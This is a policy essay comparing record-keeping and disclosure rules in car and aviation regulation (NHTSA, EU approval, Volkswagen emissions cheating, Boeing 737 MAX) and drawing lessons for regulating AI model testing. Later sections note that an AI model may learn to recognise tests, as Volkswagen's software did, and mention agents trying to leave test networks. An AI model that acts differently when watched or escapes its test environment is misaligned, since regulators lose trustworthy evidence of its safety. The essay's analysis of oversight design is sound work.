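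Companies now have five days to report a crash in which someone dies or goes to hospital, a vehicle hits a pedestrian or cyclist, or an air bag inflates. For automated cars, the five-day deadline also applies if any vehicle needs towing, and companies report most lesser crashes monthly. The maximum penalty is $27,874 per violation per day, so a single late report would take nearly 14 years to reach the cap of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

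NHTSA dealt with confidentiality before any crash happened. It announced that it would publish most of the form and gave companies no assurance of secrecy, citing the Supreme Court's 2019 decision on food stamp data. It reasoned that police forces and public databases already release most such details. Companies may ask it to withhold only three fields:

- the version of the automated system
- whether the car was within the conditions it was designed for
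- the written account of what happened

These are the fields that best explain a crash. Cruise's omission, for instance, was in its written account. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two Teslas that stopped in live motorway lanes in October 2025, one in Florida and one in Arizona. Other vehicles hit them from behind, and both drivers died. Tesla's reports confirm that driver assistance was on and that the cars were stationary, but the company had all three fields blacked out, so readers can't tell why either car stopped or whether both ran the same software.

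Redaction can also hide facts that would help a company. When Tesla's robotaxi reports appeared unredacted in 2026, they suggested that a person had been driving the car by remote control in two of the crashes. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes one in which the remote driver drove up a kerb and hit a metal fence. Readers of the redacted reports could have blamed the software for both crashes.

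Companies can also be slow to find out about crashes. Their reporting deadline starts when they receive notice of a crash, and Consumer Reports argues in *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* that this rewards them for not looking. Ford collected data from cars with its BlueCruise system to improve the product, but hadn't designed the data collection to detect crashes. It learned of one fatal crash from a social media post two weeks later, and of another from federal investigators after a month. Consumer Reports wants companies that are technically able to detect crashes to be required to do so. It also thinks the details of a crash on a public road should almost never be confidential.

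The public data also have more ordinary faults. NHTSA's *SGO 2021 01 Data Element Definitions* warns users that reports may be incomplete or unverified. According to NHTSA, some companies have confused driver assistance with automated driving, and two companies may report the same crash. The order also doesn't collect the distance each fleet drives. Ten crashes in a million miles is five times the rate of 100 crashes in 50 million, but a reader who sees only the totals would think the second fleet far worse. A list of an AI model's successful break-ins would be misleading in the same way without the number of attempts.

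### Who would hold a safety case

Congress is considering a new kind of record for automated vehicles called a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Safety cases suit new technology because the company has to explain why its system is safe even where no standard test exists.

Under the main bill, the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, the safety case would cover the car's hardware and software, the conditions it can drive in, its sensors, and how it handles pedestrians and cyclists, according to FenderBender's *House Hearing Debates Autonomous Vehicles and Data Access Issues* (2026). *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*, an analysis of the draft by the law firm Sidley, says the manufacturer would certify that it had completed the safety case and give it to the Secretary of Transportation "upon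 request". The manufacturer would therefore hold the safety case, as it holds crash test results now.

The draft would also replace the crash reporting order with a national database, open to state and local transport agencies, and require quarterly mileage reports (FreightWaves' *2026 AV bill a game changer for heavy trucking* (2026)). The mileage reports would supply the missing distances. Consumer Reports objects that the bill would let companies certify their own safety claims without independent verification. A House panel advanced the bill by 12 votes to 11 in February, and a proposed substitute text may have changed some of these details.

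A separate bill on driverless lorries, the BUILD America 250 Act, has advanced more easily. The House transport committee approved it by 62 votes to 2 on 22 May, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework For Commercial Motor Vehicles* (2026). The bill would give the Transportation Department two years to write a safety standard, and manufacturers would have to show through a safety case that their lorries are at least as safe as those with human drivers. According to FreightWaves' *BUILD America 250 Act hands AV trucks a fed framework*, the bill keeps self-certification and adds a hazard analysis and a cybersecurity plan to the file. It is unclear from either account whether the department would receive every safety case or only those it requested.

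### European approval and the Volkswagen test

In the EU, a manufacturer needs approval before it can sell a new type of car. It applies to a national authority of its choice, such as Germany's KBA or the Netherlands' RDW. A technical service, usually a specialist testing company appointed by the authority, runs the required tests or watches the manufacturer run them. The authority then adds the test reports to the manufacturer's technical documents, keeps the resulting file, and issues an approval that is valid across the EU. The manufacturer must also show that the cars it later builds will match the one that passed.

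This gives officials their own file from the start but doesn't make it public. Popa reports that RDW approved Tesla's supervised self-driving system in April 2026 and kept its safety review secret at Tesla's request. American officials allowed similar technology onto the road without prior approval. Outsiders in both places still can't check the safety reasoning for themselves.

Approval also depends on the product behaving normally during the test. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars worldwide with software that could recognise an emissions test. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency, the software in the American cars detected a test from the steering wheel position, speed, air pressure and how long the engine had been running. It switched the emissions controls fully on during a test, but on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen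 oxides, which harm the lungs.

American law, like European law, requires officials to approve a car's emissions before it goes on sale, so self-certification was not to blame for Volkswagen's deception. Officials in both places approved the cars on the basis of genuine test results, and filing those results earlier or in more detail would not have exposed the deception. American rules required Volkswagen to disclose the useful record, a description of the cars' software, but the company concealed it.

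Researchers exposed the difference between Volkswagen's emissions in laboratory tests and on the road by driving cars on public roads with measuring equipment in the boot. West Virginia University published the results in 2014, California's air regulator investigated, and Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015. In 2017 it agreed to pay $4.3 billion in US criminal and civil penalties.

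The EU then made its tests harder to anticipate. Since 2017, new types of car have had to pass an emissions test on public roads. Since September 2020, national authorities have had to check at least one vehicle for every 40,000 newly registered, or at least 50 a year in a country that registers two million. The European Commission can also test cars itself and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per vehicle. European regulators now do some of what NHTSA does, while some American campaigners want US rules to be more like Europe's. A lawyer for Families for Safe Streets argues in Streetsblog USA's *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives* that automated cars should have to pass regulator-supervised stages before companies can deploy them fully.

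### What an AI regulator could copy

NHTSA can leave test records with manufacturers partly because it has other ways to check a car. It can buy the same car as everyone else, crash it, and compare the result with a fixed standard. Except with open-weight models, an official who signs up for an AI model gets access to a system on the developer's computers. She can't easily confirm that it is the model the company tested, or that other customers are using the same one.

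She would also have trouble interpreting her result. Suppose she repeats the invented test honestly, with another 400 attempts, and gets 35% instead of 30%. Chance alone could explain the gap, since two tests of the same model could differ by about six percentage points even if every attempt is independent. A result of 45% would exceed the 40% threshold, but the company chose that threshold and no law sets one at that level.

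Cars are starting to have the same problem. The federal brake standard assumes a driver with a foot on a pedal, and in June 2026 the Transportation Department proposed dropping the pedal requirement for highly automated cars (Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*). The department is also working on requirements for how such cars behave on the road (Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push*, 2026). Until those exist, NHTSA has to rely more on what companies tell it, as it did with the Cybercab. Manufacturers can also change a car's software overnight. A crash test of the car's body remains valid after such an update, but an update to an AI system can alter the ability that the test measured.

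Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to detect the test, but an AI model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. Unannounced tests that resemble ordinary use would help, as road tests did with diesel cars, but a regulator can't just try out a model on a real hospital's network. The regulator would need realistic copies of such networks and would have to keep changing them.

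Several of NHTSA's rules would transfer easily to AI. An AI regulator could require answers under oath and decide before any filing which fields companies may withhold. It could protect a test score only until the model's release, just as NHTSA protects plans for a new car only until it goes on sale. It could also reserve the right to disclose a dangerous flaw after giving the company short notice. NHTSA's experience suggests adding a deadline for ruling on secrecy claims, so that a company can't keep a whole file from the public just by marking it confidential.

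AI developers may need to keep test records for longer than car companies do, relative to the life of the product. Years after GM redesigned its ignition switch, an engineer could still buy the new version and compare it with the original. Once a developer retires a closed model, nobody outside the company can test it, and if the test transcripts no longer exist, investigators may have little to examine except the system card.

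## How aviation regulators divide test records with manufacturers

Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rules treat the test reports behind an American airliner as permanent government records, even when the manufacturer stores them. The FAA must also approve the design before airlines can carry passengers in the aircraft, whereas American car makers certify their own vehicles. The main weakness of leaving records with the company is that officials may find a problem only after someone gets hurt. Prior approval should reduce that risk, but it does not remove it. The Boeing 737 MAX had FAA approval when two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

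### How a design gets its certificate

A manufacturer needs a type certificate, which is the FAA's approval of a design. The FAA's *Type Certification* (2023), an order to the agency's staff, sets out the procedure. The manufacturer first writes a certification plan explaining how it will show that the design meets each safety rule, whether by test, calculation or inspection. FAA staff should agree to this plan before they approve or watch any tests.

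Each test also needs its own plan, which sets out the procedure step by step and defines what counts as a pass. The company should submit the plan early enough for the FAA to approve it before the test begins. In the invented break-in test, an official would have approved the 40 tasks, the ten attempts at each and the 40% threshold before the model started. FAA inspectors also check that the part or aircraft matches the drawings. An AI regulator would need to check that the developer was testing the version it planned to release.

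An FAA employee or authorised representative watches engineering tests, such as dropping the landing gear to see whether it survives. If a test is long, the witness may watch only the critical parts and examine the equipment afterwards. The witness then signs a record confirming that the company followed the approved plan. For flight tests, the company usually flies first and reports its results. The FAA reviews the report and decides which tests to repeat.

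Finally, the company submits reports in which it argues that the evidence shows compliance, along with a signed statement that the design complies. FAA staff may choose not to read some of the data, but they can review any of it later.

### Who keeps the file

| Record | Who keeps it | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Certification plan, inspection records and FAA decisions | FAA, or the manufacturer under an agreement | No time limit stated |
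| Drawings, approved test plans, test reports and analyses | FAA, or the manufacturer under an agreement | Permanently |
| Data behind approvals by company employees acting for the FAA | Manufacturer | As long as it has this authority, after which the FAA gets them |
| FAA employees' notes and schedules | FAA | Up to the local manager |
| Results of research and development flights | Manufacturer | Outside the certification process |

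A manufacturer that stores test reports for the FAA must keep them and produce them whenever the agency asks. California and New York impose no such duty to keep AI test transcripts and give their officials no clear right to see them.

The FAA also has rules for the records when a manufacturer loses, sells or surrenders the certificate for a design. If the FAA begins to revoke a certificate, it should ask for all the data behind it. If a manufacturer that stores the file sells its certificate, the agency must agree with the new owner on how to store the file before reissuing the certificate. A separate FAA order requires a company that surrenders a certificate to hand over whatever is missing from the government's record. An AI regulator could copy these rules for developers that close or merge, or that retire a model.

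The last row of the table leaves a gap, because a company may fly a prototype many times to find out what works, and those results don't become part of the certification file. The invented company's abandoned 45% run would probably be left out too. Its engineers could describe it as development work and submit only the 400 official attempts.

### Company employees who act for the FAA

The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to check everything itself, so it authorises other people to make some findings for it. Large manufacturers, including Boeing, have a unit of their own employees who can approve the company's test reports on the FAA's behalf.

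The FAA sorts findings by how much attention they need from its staff. Managers can accept some without further review and check others if they have time, but the agency must make the most important findings itself. Under the order, managers should not reveal which delegated findings they expect to review. This is sensible, since a company might take less care with reports it knew nobody would read.

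Federal rules require the manufacturer to keep the data behind each delegated approval and a record of the decision, and to let the FAA inspect both at any time. Officials can therefore find out later why an employee approved a design, provided the employee recorded the reasons honestly.

Delegation gives the FAA access to people who know the aircraft well, but it also creates a conflict of interest. A House of Representatives inquiry into the 737 MAX found several such conflicts at Boeing, according to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*. Some employees who were supposed to represent the FAA had failed to alert it to possible safety problems. The internal monitoring teams in the White House's AI accord could face the same conflict, and they have no formal duty to a regulator.

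### Ten seconds in a simulator

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s had and mounted them further forward and higher on the wings. This made the aircraft more likely to stall in certain manoeuvres. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal part of the tail. The software could act repeatedly on a false reading from a single sensor.

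Boeing assumed that a pilot would respond to an unwanted activation of MCAS in about four seconds. In a 2012 simulator session, one of its own test pilots took more than ten seconds and judged the condition "catastrophic", CBS News reported from the House inquiry. The version that Boeing later sold could move the tail at about 0.27 degrees a second, up to 2.5 degrees at a time. It would have moved the tail about 1.1 degrees in four seconds and the full 2.5 degrees in just over nine, before a pilot who needed ten seconds had reacted.

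The simulator result appeared in six internal Boeing reports over several years, but the company never told the FAA or the airlines about it. The FAA received information about other parts of MCAS, though not all of it reached the people who needed it.

Boeing originally told the FAA that MCAS would operate only in a rare high-speed turn. In 2016, it extended the software to lower speeds and raised the maximum tail movement from about 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. That November, a senior Boeing pilot saw MCAS activate in a simulator at ordinary flying speeds and wrote that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". Boeing didn't correct what it had told the FAA group responsible for pilot training. It reminded the group of an agreement to leave MCAS out of the group's report, according to *Flyers Rights Education Fund, Inc., and Paul Hudson v. Federal Aviation Administration* (Tatel,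 2023), a court opinion that summarises Boeing's later admissions. Pilots' manuals and training materials therefore didn't mention MCAS.

Boeing's 2021 agreement with the Justice Department adds that other employees had told different FAA officials about the wider role of MCAS. The Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2020 that the FAA's flight-test staff knew of the change, while key certification engineers and the officials responsible for pilot training said they didn't. A panel of aviation regulators from several countries reported in 2019 that Boeing never assessed MCAS as a complete system in its certification documents. An official who read one of those documents could easily have missed how much the software had changed.

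An FAA office began reviewing MCAS in January 2019, after the first crash. Its draft report found that Boeing had met all certification requirements, but implied that Boeing and the FAA had made faulty assumptions about pilots' reactions. Managers were still reviewing the draft when the second aircraft crashed in March, and the agency never finished it (Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*). The House committee later read the draft remotely, but the FAA refused to give the committee a copy.

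### Knowing what to ask for

The FAA could have demanded the simulator result while it was reviewing the 737 MAX, but an official would have had no reason to ask without knowing about the session or doubting the four-second assumption. Boeing had no duty to point out the result, so the FAA's right to see every record was of little use here. The committee's report called the company's silence "inconceivable and inexcusable" and said it was a strong argument for a disclosure requirement, as Business Jet Traveler reported.

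In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers of large airliners to tell the FAA about any system that can change the aircraft's flight path without a command from the pilots, including how it can fail. They must also disclose any failure or operating condition that they expect, or have concluded, would have hazardous or catastrophic results, and submit their safety assessments of the systems involved. They must report any later discovery that would materially change what they have told the agency. A company that knowingly breaks these rules can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

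The act also requires the FAA to check the assumptions about human behaviour for new or unusual safety-critical features before it delegates the findings to company employees.

These rules would clearly have covered MCAS. They would probably have covered the ten-second result too, since the test pilot considered the condition catastrophic. But Boeing might have argued that one pilot's opinion in a simulator wasn't the company's conclusion. A stronger rule would require companies to report any test that contradicts an assumption in their safety case, whether or not managers agree with the result.

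In the invented AI case, the company would have to report any run that scored above its 40% threshold and explain why it discarded the run. An official would learn more from one page about the 45% run than from 400 transcripts that left it out. The rule would still depend on the company reporting honestly.

### A door plug with no removal record

On 5 January 2024, a panel came off a Boeing 737-9 as the plane climbed through about 14,830 feet after leaving Portland, Oregon. The panel, known as a door plug, filled an opening where some airlines have an emergency exit. Seven passengers and a flight attendant suffered minor injuries, and the crew landed safely.

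The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that investigates accidents, found that four bolts had been missing since before Boeing delivered the aircraft. NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) traces the problem to repairs at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington. Workers had removed the bolts to open the door plug so that others could repair rivets beside it, then closed it without putting the bolts back.

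Boeing's rules required a removal record whenever someone disturbed a part that had already passed inspection. The record would have listed the work needed to restore the part and who had to sign it off. Nobody created one for the plug, so no quality inspector checked it after it was closed.

Investigators asked Boeing for the paperwork and the names of the people on its door team. In March 2024, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy told a Senate committee that Boeing had provided neither after two months. Boeing supplied the names later that day and said it believed the paperwork had never existed. Security footage of the work, which took place in September 2023, was gone because Boeing kept footage for only 30 days.

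The investigators still concluded that the bolts were missing, from damage to the plug and its fittings and from a photograph that a Boeing employee had attached to a message in September. The photograph showed the plug closed, with no bolts in the three visible positions. The investigators never found the bolts or learned who had reinstalled the plug. Michigan Public (2025) reported that any one of the four bolts could have prevented the accident.

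No rule about custody could have produced this record. Even if the FAA had received a copy of everything in Boeing's files, it would have had nothing about the opening of the plug. The missing paperwork made the investigation harder. With a removal record, an inspector would also have known to check the plug and would probably have noticed the empty bolt holes.

An unrecorded change to an AI model could have a similar effect. Suppose that after the 400 attempts, an engineer at the invented company adjusts the model so that it refuses fewer harmless requests. The company's procedures can require another test if she logs the change, but if she doesn't, the managers may approve the launch based on a 30% score from an earlier version.

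AI developers have one advantage over aircraft factories because their testing software can log tests automatically instead of relying on someone to fill in a form. The release system could also block a model's release unless its digital fingerprint matches that of the version tested.

Boeing had known about problems with its removal procedure for at least ten years, and the FAA had accepted the company's attempts to fix them. The NTSB found that the agency's inspection and records systems couldn't identify such repeated faults. An AI regulator could have the same problem if it stored test files as thousands of separate documents. It would do better to record faults in a standard form, so that officials could search several years of filings for every broken grader or unlogged model change.

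### What outsiders couldn't check about the repaired 737 MAX

The FAA let the 737 MAX return to service in November 2020, after Boeing changed the software and proposed new pilot training. Flyers Rights Education Fund, a passengers' group, wanted outside experts to check the decision, so it asked for the documents the agency had relied on, including those on the software fixes, flight tests and safety analyses.

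The FAA found more than 100 documents and withheld or redacted most of them as confidential commercial information. The group sued and lost, first in a district court and then in the D.C. Circuit in June 2023.

The group accepted that Boeing normally kept such documents private, but argued that the company had lost its claim to secrecy because of promises of openness. The FAA's head had told Congress that transparency was essential to restoring trust, and Boeing's chief executive had promised "the most open book the world has ever seen". Tatel, writing for a unanimous court, considered these promises too general because neither explicitly committed to releasing the documents. An AI company could probably make similar promises in interviews without losing protection for its test files.

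The group also wanted the FAA's own comments on Boeing's work. The court let the agency withhold two documents of comments in full and redact two others, because the comments would have revealed what Boeing had submitted. The court said agencies can often release part of such comments, but accepted the FAA's explanation of why it couldn't do so for the two documents it withheld in full.

The group also argued that the methods Boeing used to show that the aircraft met the rules were in effect part of the law, which an agency can't keep secret. The court disagreed, because Boeing had developed the methods for its own aircraft and no regulation required the FAA to let other companies use them.

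Finally, the group argued that the FAA could have separated more of the harmless material from the secrets. A Boeing paralegal had said that even the tables of contents were a "roadmap" to the company's methods. The FAA said that further editing would leave only meaningless fragments. The group had no evidence to the contrary, which would have been hard to get without seeing the documents.

The district court held that the documents' importance to the public was irrelevant under this exemption, according to FOIA Advisor's *Court opinions issued Sept. 16, 2021* (2021). Six aviation safety experts supported the appeal. FlyersRights president Paul Hudson said in *FlyersRights.org Files Boeing 737 MAX Freedom of Information Act Lawsuit Reply Brief* (2023) that independent experts still couldn't determine whether the aircraft was safe.

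The FAA had published a summary of its review, and regulators in Europe, Canada and Brazil had examined the changes themselves. The decision had some outside scrutiny, but only from other governments. Independent engineers could read the FAA's conclusions but not check the calculations behind them.

The case makes it less certain that a journalist would get the table of 400 AI test outcomes. A developer could argue that the names of its tasks would reveal its testing methods, but that argument would be harder to make about a bare list of successes and failures. Officials could also write their conclusions in a separate document that doesn't describe the company's methods, which they could publish without extensive redactions.

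### Safety data held by NASA and MITRE

Aviation also has large safety databases that the regulator doesn't run. The oldest began after an airliner hit a mountain near Washington in December 1974, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly avoided the mountain. That airline had warned its own pilots, but no national system existed to warn everyone else.

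The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can use its Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA's staff remove names and other identifying details, return the part of the form that identifies the sender, and put many of the reports in a public database.

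FAA rules bar the agency from using these reports to punish anyone, except in cases involving accidents or crimes, which the programme excludes. People who report a mistake within ten days can also avoid a fine or suspension even if the FAA learns of it from another source. Among other conditions, the mistake must have been unintentional and the person must not have broken the rules in the previous five years.

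A newer programme, Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing, began in 2007. MITRE, a non-profit that runs a research centre for the FAA, combines data from airlines' flight recorders with safety reports from their employees. Suppose ten airlines each have three ground-proximity warnings on the same approach in a year. Each airline might dismiss its three as chance, but an analyst who saw all 30 would suspect a problem with the approach. Airlines can compare themselves with the group's average but can't see a named competitor's results. The FAA receives the combined findings but not each airline's raw data.

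Federal law also protects safety information that companies submit voluntarily. The FAA can withhold it from the public if disclosure would discourage others from submitting more and secrecy is consistent with the agency's safety duties. The rules allow exceptions, such as when officials need to correct a dangerous condition or investigate a crime.

These databases contain operating experience, not certification tests. In November 2018, shortly after the first crash, a 737 MAX captain reported to NASA's system that the flight manual was "inadequate and almost criminally insufficient". The report was useful evidence, but nobody could have found Boeing's 2012 simulator result there. Giving NASA or MITRE the certification files would not have replaced FAA access either, because the FAA needs those files to decide whether to approve an aircraft.

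Even when a trusted body holds safety records, someone has to act on them. In January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB then reviewed existing data and found that helicopters and airliners had come close to each other there more than 15,000 times between October 2021 and December 2024. In 85 of those cases, the aircraft were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

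A neutral organisation could run a similar service for AI. Developers' staff could report tests that nearly went wrong, such as an agent trying to leave its test network, without revealing their own names to competitors or regulators. The service could collect warnings that people might otherwise keep to themselves. It would be a poor way to collect the records a company needs for permission to release a model, because the company could choose which ones to send.

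### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Aviation, like frontier AI, has only a few important manufacturers. Boeing and Airbus make most large airliners, so regulators can negotiate a separate agreement with each company about storing its records. But regulators also depend on those companies' expertise, which makes it hard to avoid delegating reviews to their employees. An AI regulator would probably face the same choice between slow reviews by its own staff and faster reviews by the developers' employees.

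Aircraft certification is much slower than AI development. Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011 and received its certificate in 2017. FAA staff have 90 days after issuing a certificate to complete the report on their inspections and tests, while recent AI models have typically led Epoch AI's capability index for about seven weeks. An AI regulator could save time by approving one test plan for a family of models and then reviewing what had changed in each version. It would have to be careful about claims that versions are similar, though. Boeing persuaded the FAA that pilots of the previous 737 needed only a few hours of training on a computer or tablet, partly by giving a misleading account of MCAS.

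Aviation also has standards that engineers have developed over decades. Under FAA guidance, a catastrophic failure of a system on a large airliner should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Nobody could establish this by flying, because 95% confidence would require about three billion hours without a failure. Engineers instead combine the known failure rates of individual parts and check that one fault won't disable all the backups.

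Regulators have no comparable way to calculate how often an AI model will do something dangerous from the failure rates of its parts. Testing alone gives much weaker assurance. If the invented model had failed all 400 attempts, and each attempt were independent, the results would rule out only success rates above about 0.75%, again at 95% confidence. An AI regulator could still require an approved plan and a complete record, but its certificate would be much weaker evidence of safety than an airliner's.

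Aviation also has investigators who are independent of both the manufacturer and the regulator. The NTSB can subpoena records but can't fine anyone. It criticised the FAA as well as Boeing over the door plug. By contrast, the two non-profits that examined the Hugging Face attack needed OpenAI's cooperation to see its transcripts. An AI investigation board with the NTSB's powers could subpoena such records.
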